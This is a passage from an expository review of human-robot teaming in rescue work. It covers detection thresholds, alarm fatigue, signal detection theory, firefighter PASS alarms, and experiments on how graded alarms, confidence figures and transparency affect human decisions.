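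Under these rules, a team needed to rank its candidates correctly but didn't need calibrated confidence. A supervisor with three reports left and five candidates would do best to send the three most likely, whether their chances were 90%, 80% and 70% or 30%, 20% and 10%. A wrong report used up one of the team's reports but lost no points, so near the end of a run it made sense to use any remaining reports on unlikely candidates.

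An incident commander can't treat reports that way, because no server will confirm a second later whether a report is correct. Acting on a report may put a crew in danger, so the commander needs to know whether the most likely candidate has a 90% or a 30% chance of being right. The contest produced good methods for reducing many detections to a short list, but it gave teams little reason to check whether candidates rated at 60% were right about 60% of the time.

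### When the operator is too busy to look

Robinson and colleagues on CSIRO's team later analysed 16 missions to see how much the human operator adds. They began with records of four hour-long runs that the team had staged in Queensland caves when the pandemic cancelled a round of the contest. The teams correctly reported 16 of 44 objects. The operator found two of those by studying the map, though no robot had detected them. Operators steered the robots directly only 3.6% of the time, which made the researchers wonder whether the robots needed directing at all.

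The test consisted of twelve new 30-minute runs at a site in Brisbane, each with 16 objects to find. Two operators, each with about 100 hours' experience, supervised three or four ground robots. In half the runs, the operator could steer the robots, set waypoints or give an area priority. In the other half, the robots explored on their own and the operator only reviewed what they found.

| Measure | Operator could direct the robots | Robots explored by themselves |
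|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Total distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Emergency stops for safety | 2 | 3 |

Active operators found more objects, but one pair of runs accounts for much of the difference. On that course, a new obstacle had left a narrow gap. The robots exploring by themselves stalled there and found 7 objects, while the team with an active operator found 14. In four of the other five pairs, the two conditions ended within two objects of each other or level. (The lists for the individual runs give the autonomous robots 79 objects, not 81. The difference is probably two objects that the operator reviewed after time had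 run out.)

Teams with an active operator were slower to respond to what the robots found. Their two average delays add up to about 3 minutes 24 seconds from detection to report, against 1 minute 39 seconds when the operator only reviewed detections. Some delays were much longer. In the first run, a robot detected the survivor mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the detection until almost 11 minutes into the run and sent the report nearly three minutes later. The scoring gave the operator no reason to look at the mannequin first, because a survivor and a rope were each worth one point. A rescue robot's software could show detections that might be people first.

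The design of the experiment probably explains part of the gap. Nobody had asked the operators to respond quickly. They did each autonomous run after an active run on the same course, with the objects in the same places, so they had already seen most of what they were reviewing. The rules also didn't let them correct a wrong label or position in the autonomous runs, so they had less to do before sending a report.

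Still, the operators' accounts suggest that steering interfered with their other tasks. One said that "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else", and both rated the active runs as more mentally demanding. Operators could also lose time when they weren't steering. One admitted to being distracted by "robots doing cool things" during an autonomous run and sending some reports late.

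The robots also left out information the operators wanted. If a motor failed, an operator might find out only by noticing that the robot hadn't moved. One operator asked for alerts about such faults, and the other wanted warnings about ground that might be dangerous for a robot. Robinson and colleagues think that poor information about errors and intentions may have led operators to step in unnecessarily, much as Kruijff had seen in Italy. In 2026, CSIRO published a later experiment on robots that ask for help.

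The Brisbane runs complicate the Italian finding about trust. After watching the robots work alone, the operators had more confidence in them and said they would interfere less in future, even though they still found some of the robots' behaviour hard to understand. Seeing good results apparently made up for some of the missing explanations. That may not help a fire crew working with a robot for the first time. The Brisbane operators also belonged to the team that developed the system, and they had watched it succeed on courses where they could check the result.

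### Flagged images in real searches

In the search for the mountaineer Nicola Ivaldo, software flagged possible locations and people checked them, much as in the contest. Ivaldo disappeared in September 2024 on Monviso, a mountain in Piedmont. In July 2025, a mountain rescue team flew two drones over the slopes and took about 2,600 photographs in roughly five hours. Software flagged patches of colour that looked out of place, and rescuers checked those places until they found his red helmet, which revealed his position.

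A low threshold suits this kind of search because false alarms take little time to check. If examining a flagged patch takes two minutes, a hundred false alarms take less than three and a half hours, which is short compared with the ten months already spent searching. In a burning building, checking a single false alarm could mean sending two firefighters through smoke. The same detector might therefore need a different threshold, or a different form of report, depending on how slow or dangerous it is to check an alarm.

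A rescue service also can't tell from one success how often the method works. It would need to know how many flags turned out to be rocks or litter, and how many searches failed even though the missing person was in the photographs. Successful searches get more news coverage. A red helmet on snow is also about the easiest target for this software, and a climber in grey clothes on grey rock would probably be much harder to find.

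Other recent missions with professionals relied less on software. At the German chemical plant and in the collapsed buildings in Venezuela, people steered the robots and interpreted live video, as rescuers had done in New York 25 years earlier.

### A comparison still to be made

Almost none of these trials varied how the robot reported its uncertainty. Researchers instead changed the robot, the site or the operator's freedom to intervene. CSIRO's two groups of runs, for example, used the same list of detections. The third-placed team's supervisor had a confidence figure for every finding, but without a comparison nobody can tell whether it led to better reports or the supervisor mostly looked at the pictures. Laboratory researchers have compared kinds of alarm for decades, but usually with simpler tasks and no real robots.

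The Subterranean Challenge would be a good basis for such a test, because the organisers know where every object is. Supervisors could review recorded detections with the confidence figures visible in half the runs and hidden in the rest. Researchers could count wrong reports and missed objects, and measure how long each survivor waited on the list. They could also add an incident commander who hears the findings only by radio and must decide where to send a crew.

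## How many false alarms can people take before they stop responding?

A low detection threshold can produce many false alarms, and supervisors may then start to answer alarms slowly or not at all, which researchers call alarm fatigue. Nobody has found a fixed number of false alarms at which it sets in. People respond less readily as the share of true alarms falls, but the size of the effect seems to depend on how easily they can check an alarm and what else they have to do.

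### Hits, misses and the threshold

Signal detection theory sorts a detector's results into four kinds. When software searches images for people, a hit is an image with a person that it flags, and a miss is an image with a person that it doesn't flag. A false alarm is an image without a person that it flags, and a correct rejection is an image without a person that it leaves unflagged. The hit rate is the share of images with a person that the software flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images without a person that it flags.

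Suppose the software gives every image a score. The scores of images without a person form a bell-shaped curve, and the scores of images with a person form another curve further to the right. The curves overlap because a hot radiator can score as high as a child seen through smoke. The threshold for reporting a person lies somewhere in that overlap, and lowering it produces more hits but also more false alarms.

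To get more hits and fewer false alarms together, engineers need a better detector, one whose curves lie further apart. The measure of this is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", which is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has z values of 1.28 and −1.64, so its d′ is about 2.9. A detector that guesses at random has a d′ of zero. A better camera or better training images can raise d′, but moving the threshold does not change it.

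### Two people in a thousand images

Suppose a drone photographs a hillside, software divides the photographs into 1,000 tiles, and two of the tiles contain a person. With the detector above, the software flags 1.8 of those two tiles on average. It also flags 5% of the other 998, which is about 50. The operator gets about 52 alarms, and under 4% of them are true. That percentage is the alarm precision, the share of alarms that are true:

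alarm precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 1.8 ÷ 51.7 ≈ 3.5%

The precision is low because people are rare on the hillside. If 200 of the tiles contained a person, the same detector would produce 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, a precision of 82%. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a precision of about 95% after testing the detector on images half of which showed people, but a mountain rescue team would get much lower precision in a real search.

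With a higher threshold, the detector's alarms are more believable, but it misses more people. The table shows this trade-off for the same detector on the same hillside, assuming its scores follow normal distributions.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | False alarms in 1,000 tiles | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 50 | 3.5% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 5 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 1 | 47% |

Even when the software misses more than half the people, slightly more than half of its alarms are still false.

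False-alarm rates are also misleading when a detector runs continuously. In *Evidence of Absence*, Xu and Sankar (2026) tested software that listens for vehicles hidden around a corner and warns the driver. They set it to allow false positives in 1%, 2% or 5% of the moments when no vehicle was approaching. Those settings produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms an hour. The software made about ten estimates a second, or 36,000 an hour, so even the 1% setting produced roughly one false alarm a minute.

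The hourly figures are rough because Xu and Sankar had only about six minutes of recordings without an approaching vehicle, so 58 false alarms an hour represents about six alarms. These recordings also came from a parked car. When the car was moving, an earlier version of the detector produced about 1,660 false alarms an hour. In those conditions, Xu and Sankar's rule at its 2% setting detected only 29% of the hidden vehicles. A rescue robot that listens for voices while its motors run may have similar trouble.

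### The alarm that firefighters tune out

Firefighters already wear a detector that gives false alarms. A personal alert safety system, or PASS, is a motion sensor that sounds a loud tone if its wearer stays still for about 30 seconds, so that others can find a firefighter who has collapsed. But it also sounds when firefighters stay still to wait for orders or kneel with a hose.

Adams (2001), a Florida fire officer, surveyed 32 firefighters and chief officers for a course project, *Distress Alert Signals From Personal Alert Safety Systems Devices Do Not Trigger*. Twenty-eight had heard a PASS alarm without sensing any urgency, and 26 had heard one that did not change what crews were doing. Most had devices they had to switch on by hand, and 62% of that group left them off because they found them a nuisance. After a 1999 fire in Washington, searchers found one fallen firefighter's manual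 device switched off. Another firefighter's automatic device helped them reach him sooner, but both men died.

Adams thought that false alarms had trained firefighters not to react. To test this, a polygraph examiner recorded the breathing, pulse and sweating of four firefighters and four other people while they listened to sounds from a fire. A nearby PASS alarm startled all eight for a moment, and then they relaxed. Six reacted strongly to a recording of a mother saying that her baby was still inside.

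The people who weren't firefighters reacted to the alarm in much the same way, even though they had never had a chance to learn to ignore it. They took it for a car alarm or a smoke alarm, so the tone may not sound urgent. Some crews may also not notice it. When Adams mixed it with background noise, only three of the eight listeners picked it out, while all eight noticed the mother. Eight listeners are too few to show which explanation matters most, but the result gives some reason for a robot to report a casualty in words instead of using another tone.

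Even a commander who acts on an alarm may not believe it. Fire Engineering's *National Fire Fighter Near-Miss Reporting System* describes a basement fire where the commander heard a PASS alarm and shouted towards it, assuming that someone was just standing still. Then the dispatcher reported an emergency signal from a firefighter's radio, and the commander saw the alarm's light blinking inside the front door. He sent someone in, still annoyed that a colleague had let the alarm go off. The rescuer found a firefighter about thirty feet inside and dragged him out. The man had run out of air on the basement stairs, lost his direction and fallen, which knocked off his face mask.

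The device had worked as intended, and Fire Engineering points out that it does so in most "false" alarms, because it detects stillness rather than danger. Similarly, a thermal camera detects warmth rather than people. If a robot reports "warm shape, possible casualty" and the crew finds a radiator, they can at least see what went wrong.

The problem has persisted. In FireRescue1's *Is that my PASS alarm?*, first published in 2021, a fire instructor describes a video in which firefighters keep working while a PASS alarm sounds. The instructor wants crews to prevent false activations and to respond to every alarm as if a colleague were in trouble. Crews may find it hard to keep responding that way if nearly every alarm is set off by someone who is just standing still.

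### What false alarms do to silence

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of trusting an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is taking no action when it is silent. In theory, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance. If a detector often mistakes radiators for people but never overlooks anyone, an operator has good reason to doubt its alarms but can still trust its silence.

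*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 30-second trials, the gauge left its safe range (a failure) and the student had to press a key. One group had no help, and the other three had a computer voice that was supposed to announce each failure. The voice was always right for one of these groups and right in 60% of trials for the other two. In one of those two groups, it announced all 40 failures but also spoke in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. In the other, it never gave a false alarm but announced 8 of the 40 failures.

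| Type of aid | Students' sensitivity (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| 60% right, prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| 60% right, prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The false alarms did more harm than the misses. Students who heard many false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.37 seconds for the group whose aid never gave a false alarm. Dixon and colleagues think these students were checking the gauge first. Even so, they went along with about a third of the false alarms.

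Students whose aid gave false alarms were also worse with the joystick than students with a perfect aid, even in the seconds before any alarm. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded, but apparently they kept looking. The false alarms had weakened their reliance on the aid's silence as well as their compliance with its alarms. Misses did not have both effects, because students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alarms as fast as students with the perfect one.

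False alarms may spread distrust this way because people notice them more, whereas a miss can pass without anyone knowing. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tried to remove that difference. They asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred images, showed a red or green cue before each image, and told the students after every answer whether it was correct. In two groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. The group whose red cues were right 95% of the time relied on the green cues, but the group whose red cues were right only 75% of the time did not. Making the green cues less accurate didn't change how students responded to red ones. So the effect remained even when both kinds of error were equally visible. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss, and so stop trusting an all-clear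 as soon as they doubt the system at all.

Not every experiment finds this spillover. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reports that participants who received feedback after each trial adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence separately, much as Meyer's theory predicts. It also combines results from earlier experiments, in which people were more likely to comply without checking when alarm precision was higher, and more likely to check when the aid performed worse. That suggests people often check a poor alarm before they act. In a fire, the delay could matter almost as much as not responding.

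The case against false alarms depends partly on the fact that students in the experiment could always read the gauge themselves. Those with the miss-prone aid caught about 95% of the failures it missed. If a robot passes a person in a dark room without raising an alarm, there may be nobody else looking into that room. The experiment therefore probably understates the harm that misses would do in a search.

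### Is a poor aid worse than none?

A common rule of thumb is that an aid does more harm than good if it is right less than about 70% of the time. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon derived this figure in a 2007 review of 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working alone. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a margin of error from 63% to 77%. Other papers put the limit at about 75%.

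The US Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether it could use the rule to decide when software that predicts aircraft conflicts was good enough to show to more controllers. To find out, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis with 12 studies and measured the size of each effect. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the margin of error ran from 39% to 72%, so the result is only weak support for the rule.

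Only two of the 12 studies found any harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the experiment with the gauge. Without those two, there would have been no crossing point to calculate. In other studies, aids with less than 70% reliability helped. Rein and colleagues also found no reliable link between alarm precision and benefit. In one visual search task, an aid helped considerably even though only 23% of its alarms were true.

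More reliable aids tend to help more. For example, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved people's ability to tell signals from noise. The evidence that aids become harmful below a fixed level of reliability is much weaker. When an aid does harm, one likely reason is that people keep following it after its errors have made it worse than their own judgement.

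The rule has a more basic problem in searches. It defines reliability as the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly raises no alarm. The detector on the hillside classifies about 950 of the 1,000 tiles correctly, so its reliability is 95%, far above the limit, even though more than 96% of its alarms are false. Software that never raised an alarm would be 99.8% reliable by this measure, but it would miss every missing person.

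Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the conflict software. It passed their 65% mark if they counted all the aircraft pairs it had correctly not flagged, and failed if they counted none of them. A rescue service that asks a supplier for "at least 70% reliability" could get almost any system, because the figure depends on how many correct non-alerts are counted. The service would learn more from the hit rate and the number of false alarms in a typical search.

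### When extra false alarms are worth having

Wickens, who worked on the gauge experiment, also produced some of the best evidence on the other side, with Colcombe. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, student pilots did a joystick task while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. An alarm that was right about 75% of the time helped them. It made as many misses as false alarms for the first 12 pilots. Wickens and Colcombe then lowered the threshold for another 12 so that there were four false alarms for every miss.

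The second group was much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89, and also did better with the joystick. The pilots could apparently check the display less often because the alarm seldom missed anything. They were about a second slower to respond in some conditions, which is a mild form of alarm fatigue. Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain why detection improved so much, since the alarm was only slightly better in the second experiment.

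The pilots' results may differ from those of the gauge experiment because a smaller share of their alarms were false. About 70% of the alarms in the pilots' low-threshold condition were true, compared with 56% for the students' false-alarm-prone aid. That aid also sounded in four out of five safe trials, while the pilots' alarm sounded for fewer than half of the harmless aircraft. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems that look for very rare events, where well under half of the alarms may be true. Searches for missing people usually have a similarly low share of true alarms.

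Professionals seem to cope with more false alarms than the laboratory results suggest. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts warning working air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded late. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert. Earlier research in health care, however, had linked false alarms to ignored alarms.

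Other figures from air traffic control show why an unanswered alert hasn't necessarily been ignored. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for en route aircraft and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts. According to *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, controllers didn't respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in one West African system were false.

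Air traffic controllers can dismiss a false alert at a glance because they have a radar picture and often notice a conflict before the software detects it. An incident commander who hears "possible casualty" over the radio can't rule out a false alarm that quickly.

The strongest reason for accepting false alarms in a rescue is that a missed person may die, while a wasted check usually costs only time. If p is the alarm precision, checking an alarm is worthwhile when

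p × value of finding a person > (1 − p) × cost of a wasted check

At a precision of 3.5%, there are about 28 false alarms for every true one, so the checks are worthwhile if finding a person is worth more than 28 wasted checks. If each check on the hillside takes two minutes, 28 of them take less than an hour, which almost any search team would accept. In a burning building, the same precision could mean sending crews into smoke 28 times for nothing. Because each false alarm there puts the crew in danger, the argument for a low threshold is much weaker.

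The calculation also assumes that someone checks every alarm. If an operator tired of false alarms checks only two-thirds of them, a detector with a 90% hit rate leads to the discovery of about 60% of the people. The stricter setting in the earlier table has a hit rate of only 64%, but it produces about six alarms instead of 52. An operator who checked all six would find slightly more people. (A skilled operator would do better than this at the low threshold by skipping mainly the alarms that looked false.)

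### From the laboratory to a burning building

Most of these experiments differ from a rescue in ways that probably matter. Nobody was in danger, about half the trials contained something to find, and participants made dozens or hundreds of decisions, with many learning immediately whether each one was right. A fire crew might hear three alarms from a robot in one incident and none for the next two months, and the crew might never learn whether a shape it couldn't reach was a person.

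A single short incident may therefore produce too few alarms to cause alarm fatigue. Crews are more likely to arrive already fatigued by earlier alarms. In Adams's survey, 25 of the 32 respondents had heard PASS alarms while waiting for an assignment, when there was usually no reason to worry. A robot that raises an alarm at every radiator during drills could likewise lead crews to expect false alarms before its first real fire. What people hear about a machine may also affect how they respond to it. The students with the gauge knew from the start that their aid would be prone to false alarms or to misses.

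The near-miss report suggests that a second source of evidence can get people to respond to an alarm they don't believe. The commander acted after a radio signal and a blinking light were added to the tone. A robot could look at a warm shape from another angle, or listen for breathing, before its operator calls the commander. If the new evidence is largely independent of the first, this can remove many false alarms without missing as many people as a higher threshold would. A second look by the same camera through the same smoke would help less, because it could repeat the first mistake.

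It would also make sense to use different thresholds for the operator and the commander. An operator can look at a flagged image and dismiss a radiator in a few seconds, so the software can show the operator doubtful shapes. The commander may have to risk a crew to check a report, and should probably hear only about those the operator has checked and not dismissed, unless no one has time to look. This could happen often, because operators who are also steering robots can be slow to open images, as in the Brisbane trials.

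## Do people decide better when a robot says how sure it is?

Engineers can set several thresholds for a robot's alarms and give each its own message, such as "possible casualty" for lower confidence and "probable casualty" for higher, or they can have the robot report its confidence as a number. In experiments, people treat confident and doubtful messages differently, but their decisions don't always improve. A confidence rating seems to help most when it is lower in the cases the machine gets wrong, and when the person can act differently because of it.

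### Splitting one threshold into several

A plain alarm sounds whenever a score passes a single threshold. A graded alarm adds a higher threshold, so scores between the two produce a warning and scores above the higher one produce a full alarm. The detector's d′ stays the same, because the new threshold only sorts alerts the detector would have raised anyway. But alarm precision is higher for the full alarms and lower for the warnings than it was for the plain alarm. If the robot in the corridor had thresholds at 0.5 and 0.8, its warm shape with a score of 0.6 would appear as "possible casualty", and a shape with a score of 0.95 would appear as "probable casualty".

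*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared plain and graded alarms while people also worked on a second task. With the graded alarm, people reported more trust, complied more with alarms and did better at both tasks. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) reports that people responded to fewer alerts in total with the graded system, but chose them better. They responded to about 70% of the plain alarms, of which only 43% were true. With the graded system, they responded to 99% of the red alarms, of which 88% were true, and 31% of the warnings, of which 29% were true.

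Wiczorek and colleagues then tested a fourth level. They had 44 students order chemicals, which meant subtracting three-digit numbers, while a simulated control system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. After each alert, a student had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container and could not inspect it first. All the systems had equally good detectors, and each raised 68 alerts.

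| System | Message | Times shown | True alerts (approx.) | Average responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Red: "too high" | 68 | 29 | 38 |
| Three levels | Red: "too high" | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Yellow: "potentially too high" | 52 | 15 | 12 |
| Four levels | Red: "too high" | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Amber: "probably too high" | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| | Yellow: "potentially too high" | 34 | 6 | 1 |

The remaining level is a green light for "ok". The students had no information besides the message, so these figures imply that they repaired about 22 good containers with the plain alarm, 11 with three levels and 9 with four. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly between the systems.

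In a rescue, missed warnings may matter more. With three warning levels, the yellow warnings covered about half of the faulty containers, and students ignored more than three-quarters of the yellow warnings. The scoring encouraged this, because students lost two points whether they missed a faulty container or repaired a good one. When both errors carry the same penalty, it makes sense to ignore any alert that is less than 50% likely to be true. A fire crew with the same habit would ignore most reports of a "possible casualty", including many of the true ones.

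The students responded to almost none of the yellow warnings in the four-level system, so they may have treated yellow as green. In that case, a plain alarm with a higher threshold should work just as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, added such an alarm to the comparison. People separated true alerts from false ones better with it, and with the four-level system, than with a low-threshold plain alarm, but the three-level system brought no such improvement. Although the high-threshold alarm's detector missed more real problems than the other detectors did, people missed the fewest when using it, presumably because they responded to more of its alarms. These results don't settle where to put the threshold, since the student pilots tested by Wickens and Colcombe did better with a lower one.

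Graded alarms may also lose their advantage when alerts are harder to check. In Wiczorek and Manzey's work, people performed best when they had a graded alarm and could also look at the raw data. But Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no benefit over plain alarms when they made the data harder to check. Graded alarms are therefore probably more useful on the operator's screen, where checks are quick, than over the commander's radio.

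### When the machine is usually right

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) found that graded advice can even do harm. Graduate students searched X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items, which were in 30% of the images. A plain alarm labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe". A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images on which the system was less confident. Every student used both alarms. The system was right 70% of the time for six students, 80% for another six and 90% for the other six.

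With the plain alarm, the students did better than the machine alone at all three levels of machine accuracy, though their advantage in d′ shrank from about 70% to 11% as the machine improved. With the graded alarm and the 90% accurate machine, their average d′ was only 1.87. They would have scored 2.56 by agreeing with the machine every time.

Zhou suggests that the extra messages added confusion and stress but little information. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the 90% machine gave one of its two doubtful messages for only 16 images in 100. A student who tossed a coin for those 16 and followed the machine on the rest would still have scored about 2.3. So some students probably overruled confident messages too. In a group of six, one or two people who did this often could account for most of the drop.

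Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less reliable machines and plain alarms suit reliable ones. The evidence for using graded alarms on less reliable machines is weak, because the two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80% reliability. That evidence comes mainly from interviews, in which students who used the 70% reliable machine wanted more information even if it slowed them down.

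Students with the 90% machine gave their highest trust ratings to a third mode, which hid every image the machine had judged safe. In 100 images, that would have hidden three of the 30 forbidden items. A robot's display also hides possible detections if it draws no box around objects scored below 0.5, and an operator might like that display too.

### What else a robot can disclose

A robot can report more about itself than its confidence. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a three-level model of transparency. At the first level, the machine reports its current state, goals and plans. At the second, it adds its reasoning. At the third, it adds what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are.

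At the first level, the corridor robot could report that it is searching the second floor for people and heading for the far wall. At the second, it could add that it suspects a casualty because of a warm shape near the floor. At the third, it could add that the shape is 60% likely to be a person and that it may not get past the debris. Confidence belongs to the third level, but a robot can report it without the other two, in which case an operator who hears only "60%" doesn't learn that smoke is the problem.

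McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether seeing a system's confidence helped 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, helped by a neural network that detected ice on the aircraft and advised on how to handle it. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall. The other half could also see its current confidence, which changed during the flight. The pilots who saw its current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and judged the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

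That is good evidence for showing confidence, because the participants were professionals and the researchers counted stalls as well as collecting opinions. But Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that, with the display, a common strategy among the pilots was to reject all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

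*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested several kinds of explanation with a simulated robot that scouted buildings for gunmen and dangerous chemicals. After each report, the participant decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time, then entered the building and found out whether the robot had been right. One version of the robot never made a mistake. The other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it occasionally called a dangerous building safe. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

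| What the robot reported | Correct decisions | Successful missions | Trust in its ability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" or "dangerous" only | 71.9% | 52.2% | 4.31 |
| Also readings from camera and chemical sensor | 74.0% | 43.0% | 4.28 |
| Also readings from camera, chemical sensor and microphone | 87.0% | 93.7% | 6.07 |
| Also its confidence, such as "78% confident" | 91.9% | 97.0% | 6.15 |

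The confidence figure helped because it fell when the robot had missed a danger. If the camera missed a gunman but the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation, the conflict lowered the robot's confidence that the building was safe. Participants could learn to put on the gear whenever the robot reported "safe" with low confidence. The readings from two sensors gave no such warning, because neither sensor could detect what the camera had missed. When the robot was always right, none of the explanations made a significant difference.

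The size of the improvement is less certain. Wang and colleagues added the confidence and three-sensor messages in a second round of the study, so those groups were recruited separately from their comparison groups. They also excluded 18 of the 220 participants for incomplete entries, all from groups that received explanations. The participants who remained in those groups may have been more patient or careful than average.

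People who saw only the confidence figure also felt they understood how the robot made its decisions, though the figure contained no information about how. They could avoid the robot's mistakes but had no way to discover that the camera was broken. In a fire, an operator who knew about the fault could clean the lens or switch to another sensor.

### An accurate figure that didn't help

Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit from confidence information, even though it was accurate. Their 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60% of the time). The students knew these percentages. Average sensitivity (d′) was 1.98 with the labels and 1.99 without them.

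The labels changed how willing the students were to agree with the software, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. When the label showed high confidence, they accepted 91% of the correct advice and rejected 64% of the wrong advice. When it showed some confidence, they accepted 87% of the correct advice and rejected 74% of the wrong advice.

One likely reason is that neither label justified changing the decision. There were only two vehicles to choose from, so students with no other information were still better off following advice that was 60% likely to be right. The lower label could help only by prompting them to check the advice more carefully. They took longer when they saw that label, but their accuracy didn't improve overall.

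Bartlett and McCarley had similar results with a task in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. They gave the machine's certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1. None of these helped people use the machine's advice better.

Tatasciore and colleagues had more success with a display that covered the first two levels of Chen's model and part of the third. When students could see which factors the software had considered and how it had scored each vehicle, their average d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and they decided faster. But nearly all of the improvement came from accepting more correct advice. They rejected 73% of the wrong advice, compared with 72% with the simpler display, so even a good explanation seems to do more to persuade people than to make them wary.

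### A rescue simulation with random confidence

The experiment closest to a rescue is in *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wolff, 2022), a master's thesis from Arizona State University. In it, 66 volunteers guided a robot through a simulated building after a disaster. Experimenters secretly played the robot and the incident commander. For each victim, the robot recommended a first-aid kit, a medical team, an evacuation or no action, and the volunteer made the choice. The volunteers knew that the robot was right 70% of the time. Its errors were due to something in the surroundings, such as fire or dust, that the volunteer had to notice.

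The evidence that confidence information raised trust is weak, despite the claim in the abstract. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.34 with confidence information and 5.20 without it in the first mission, and 5.14 and 5.09 in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. Volunteers followed about 70% of the robot's recommendations whether or not they saw its confidence.

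The design makes even these results hard to interpret. According to the methods chapter, every volunteer did the first mission without confidence information and the second with it. The effect of that information would then be hard to separate from the effects of practice and the second mission's greater difficulty, as Wolff acknowledges. But the results chapter gives scores with and without confidence information for both missions, which would be impossible if everyone had followed that order. The thesis doesn't explain the discrepancy.

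A bigger problem is that Wolff randomised the confidence values across victims. The values averaged 70% over a mission, which matched the robot's accuracy, but a wrong recommendation was as likely to come with 90% confidence as a right one. Volunteers couldn't use the values to decide which advice to reject, so their best option was to ignore them. At most, the experiment could therefore show whether people like a robot better when it gives a confidence value, not whether informative values help them decide.

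### Following a robot into the wrong corridor

In the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots, Paul Robinette and colleagues filled a Georgia Tech hallway with artificial smoke. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, the smoke set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted door they had come in by.

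In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it make mistakes. The researchers had expected those people to ignore it. In smaller follow-up tests, some people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken, and a few followed its directions to a dark room blocked by furniture.

It is less clear how much of this was overtrust. The smoke was in the hallway people had entered by, so the back exit may have seemed sensible anyway. They also knew they were in a university study, where somebody was presumably responsible for their safety. And a robot that is bad at finding a conference room might still direct people to an exit correctly.

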